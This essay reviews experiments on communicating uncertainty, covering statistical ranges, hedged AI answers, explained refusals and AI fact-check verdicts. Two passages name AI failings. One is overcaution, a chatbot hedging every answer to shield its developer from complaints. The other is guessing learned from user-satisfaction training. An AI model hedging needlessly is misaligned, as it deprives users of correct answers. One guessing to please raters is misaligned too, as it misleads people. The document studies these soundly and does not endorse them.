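Developers may worry that users will lose trust in a system that admits uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this for statistics in four experiments on 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, participants read about unemployment, tiger numbers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

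Across the four experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.15. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 after the verbal statement and hardly changed after the range. Adding the word "estimated" didn't make people see the number as uncertain. In a test with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article, a range around the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

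Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same when they tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. Giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source. Readers interpret ranges differently, though. In studies covered in the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

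These results favour precise statements of uncertainty over vague ones, not simply numbers over words. Readers learn less from "somewhat higher or lower" than from a range, so it is sensible for them to trust the figure less. A chatbot can give a range when asked about unemployment, but if someone asks whether the minister took a bribe, there is no estimate to put a range around. The nearest equivalent is to name the records that are missing.

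### Hedged answers from AI

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the tone and detail of AI answers. Their 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Responses were hedged ("I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro"), neutral, or insistent that the answer was right. Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs most.

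On the factual claims, the AI was always right, yet participants' accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 80.0%. Across both tasks, 19.3% of judgements moved away from the AI's position. Misreading explains part of this, because the share fell to 12.2% when Wu and colleagues compared judgements with what participants thought the AI had said. Participants were more likely to move away from the AI's position after a hedged response. Hedging a well-supported answer can therefore leave people less accurate than stating it plainly would.

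Hedging is useful when the AI is wrong. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. Wu and colleagues add that this reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. The two findings are compatible because a hedge makes people rely less on an answer. A system should therefore hedge only when its evidence is weak. If a chatbot hedges everything, perhaps to protect its developer from complaints, people lose much of the benefit of its correct answers.

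### Whether giving a reason helps

A bare "unsure" leaves out what the system searched, what it found and what would settle the matter. Two studies from 2026 come close to testing whether adding this information helps.

Nahar and colleagues showed 599 Americans 18 questions with answers that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. Some answers were correct and some were deliberately false. In four of the five groups, two or four of the answers were refusals. Two of those groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", and the other two also saw a reason, either too little relevant information or conflicting information. When there were two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, the increase, from 1.24 to 1.41, was not significant.

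Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A developer who trains a chatbot on users' satisfaction could therefore teach it to guess, just as benchmarks that score only accuracy do. Participants also didn't see the system's other answers as more accurate when it refused some questions. Nahar and colleagues did not measure what people came to believe about the questions the AI refused. The explanations in their study were only a few words long and didn't describe a search.

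The other study is *Show me the evidence* (2026), by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, some of whom had earlier interviewed fact-checkers. They gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents to open. One group saw the verdict and score without an explanation. A second also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

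| What participants saw | Used a correct verdict | Used an incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Also an explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Also an explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. Readers relied most on the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Those given no explanation were the most likely to do this, which may have made up for not having one. Some readers found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. One explanation listed points for and against the same verdict, all taken from the same document. A short statement of what is missing might work better than a list of everything that affected the model's score.

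But this AI never abstained. For example, it called a claim about windmills false with 31% certainty instead of saying that it didn't know. No experiment described here compared the beliefs of readers who saw only the verdict "unproven" with those of readers who were also told what was searched, what was found and which record was missing.

Whether to use a label or a sentence for unproven claims is also an open question. He, Horne and Nevo cite studies in which adding detail made fact-checks more effective, but those studies concern corrections of false claims, and they describe the role of design as small. Detail could also backfire. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support, so a chatbot that lists ten pages it searched might sound authoritative about a claim that none of them addresses.

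### Surveys, single sittings and known answers

Nearly all of these results come from paid volunteers answering questions in one sitting, whereas real users choose what to ask. When DeVerna and colleagues let people decide whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who opened one were about 28 points more likely to believe the false headlines that ChatGPT gave an uncertain verdict on. They may already have believed the headlines and wanted confirmation. Survey format also affects responses. According to the meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, people are more sceptical of headlines presented as social media posts than of headlines in plain text.

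Single-session experiments also can't show how people respond to a chatbot that says "unproven" every week and is later proved right to have waited. People might trust it more, or they might stop asking it.

The most serious limit of these experiments for this subject is that they use claims with known answers. If a headline is false, an experiment will count an "unsure" verdict as a failure whenever belief in the headline doesn't fall, even if the evidence was thin when the headline appeared. Researchers also sometimes misjudge the answers. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* reports that one of 15 supposedly false headlines, about bats as the source of the virus, proved "more misleading or unverified than untrue". Removing it didn't change the results. Other experiments exclude abstention by design. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested several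 set-ups and used one that never declined to answer.

Researchers could avoid much of this problem by using claims that are unsettled now but will soon have an answer, such as the one Snopes checked about *Breaking Bad* leaving Netflix on a certain date. They could show people these claims with only the label "unproven", with a full account of the evidence, or with no verdict, and ask each person how likely the claim is to be true. Once the answer is known, they could score those estimates, then tell participants the outcome and see which group updates its beliefs most readily.
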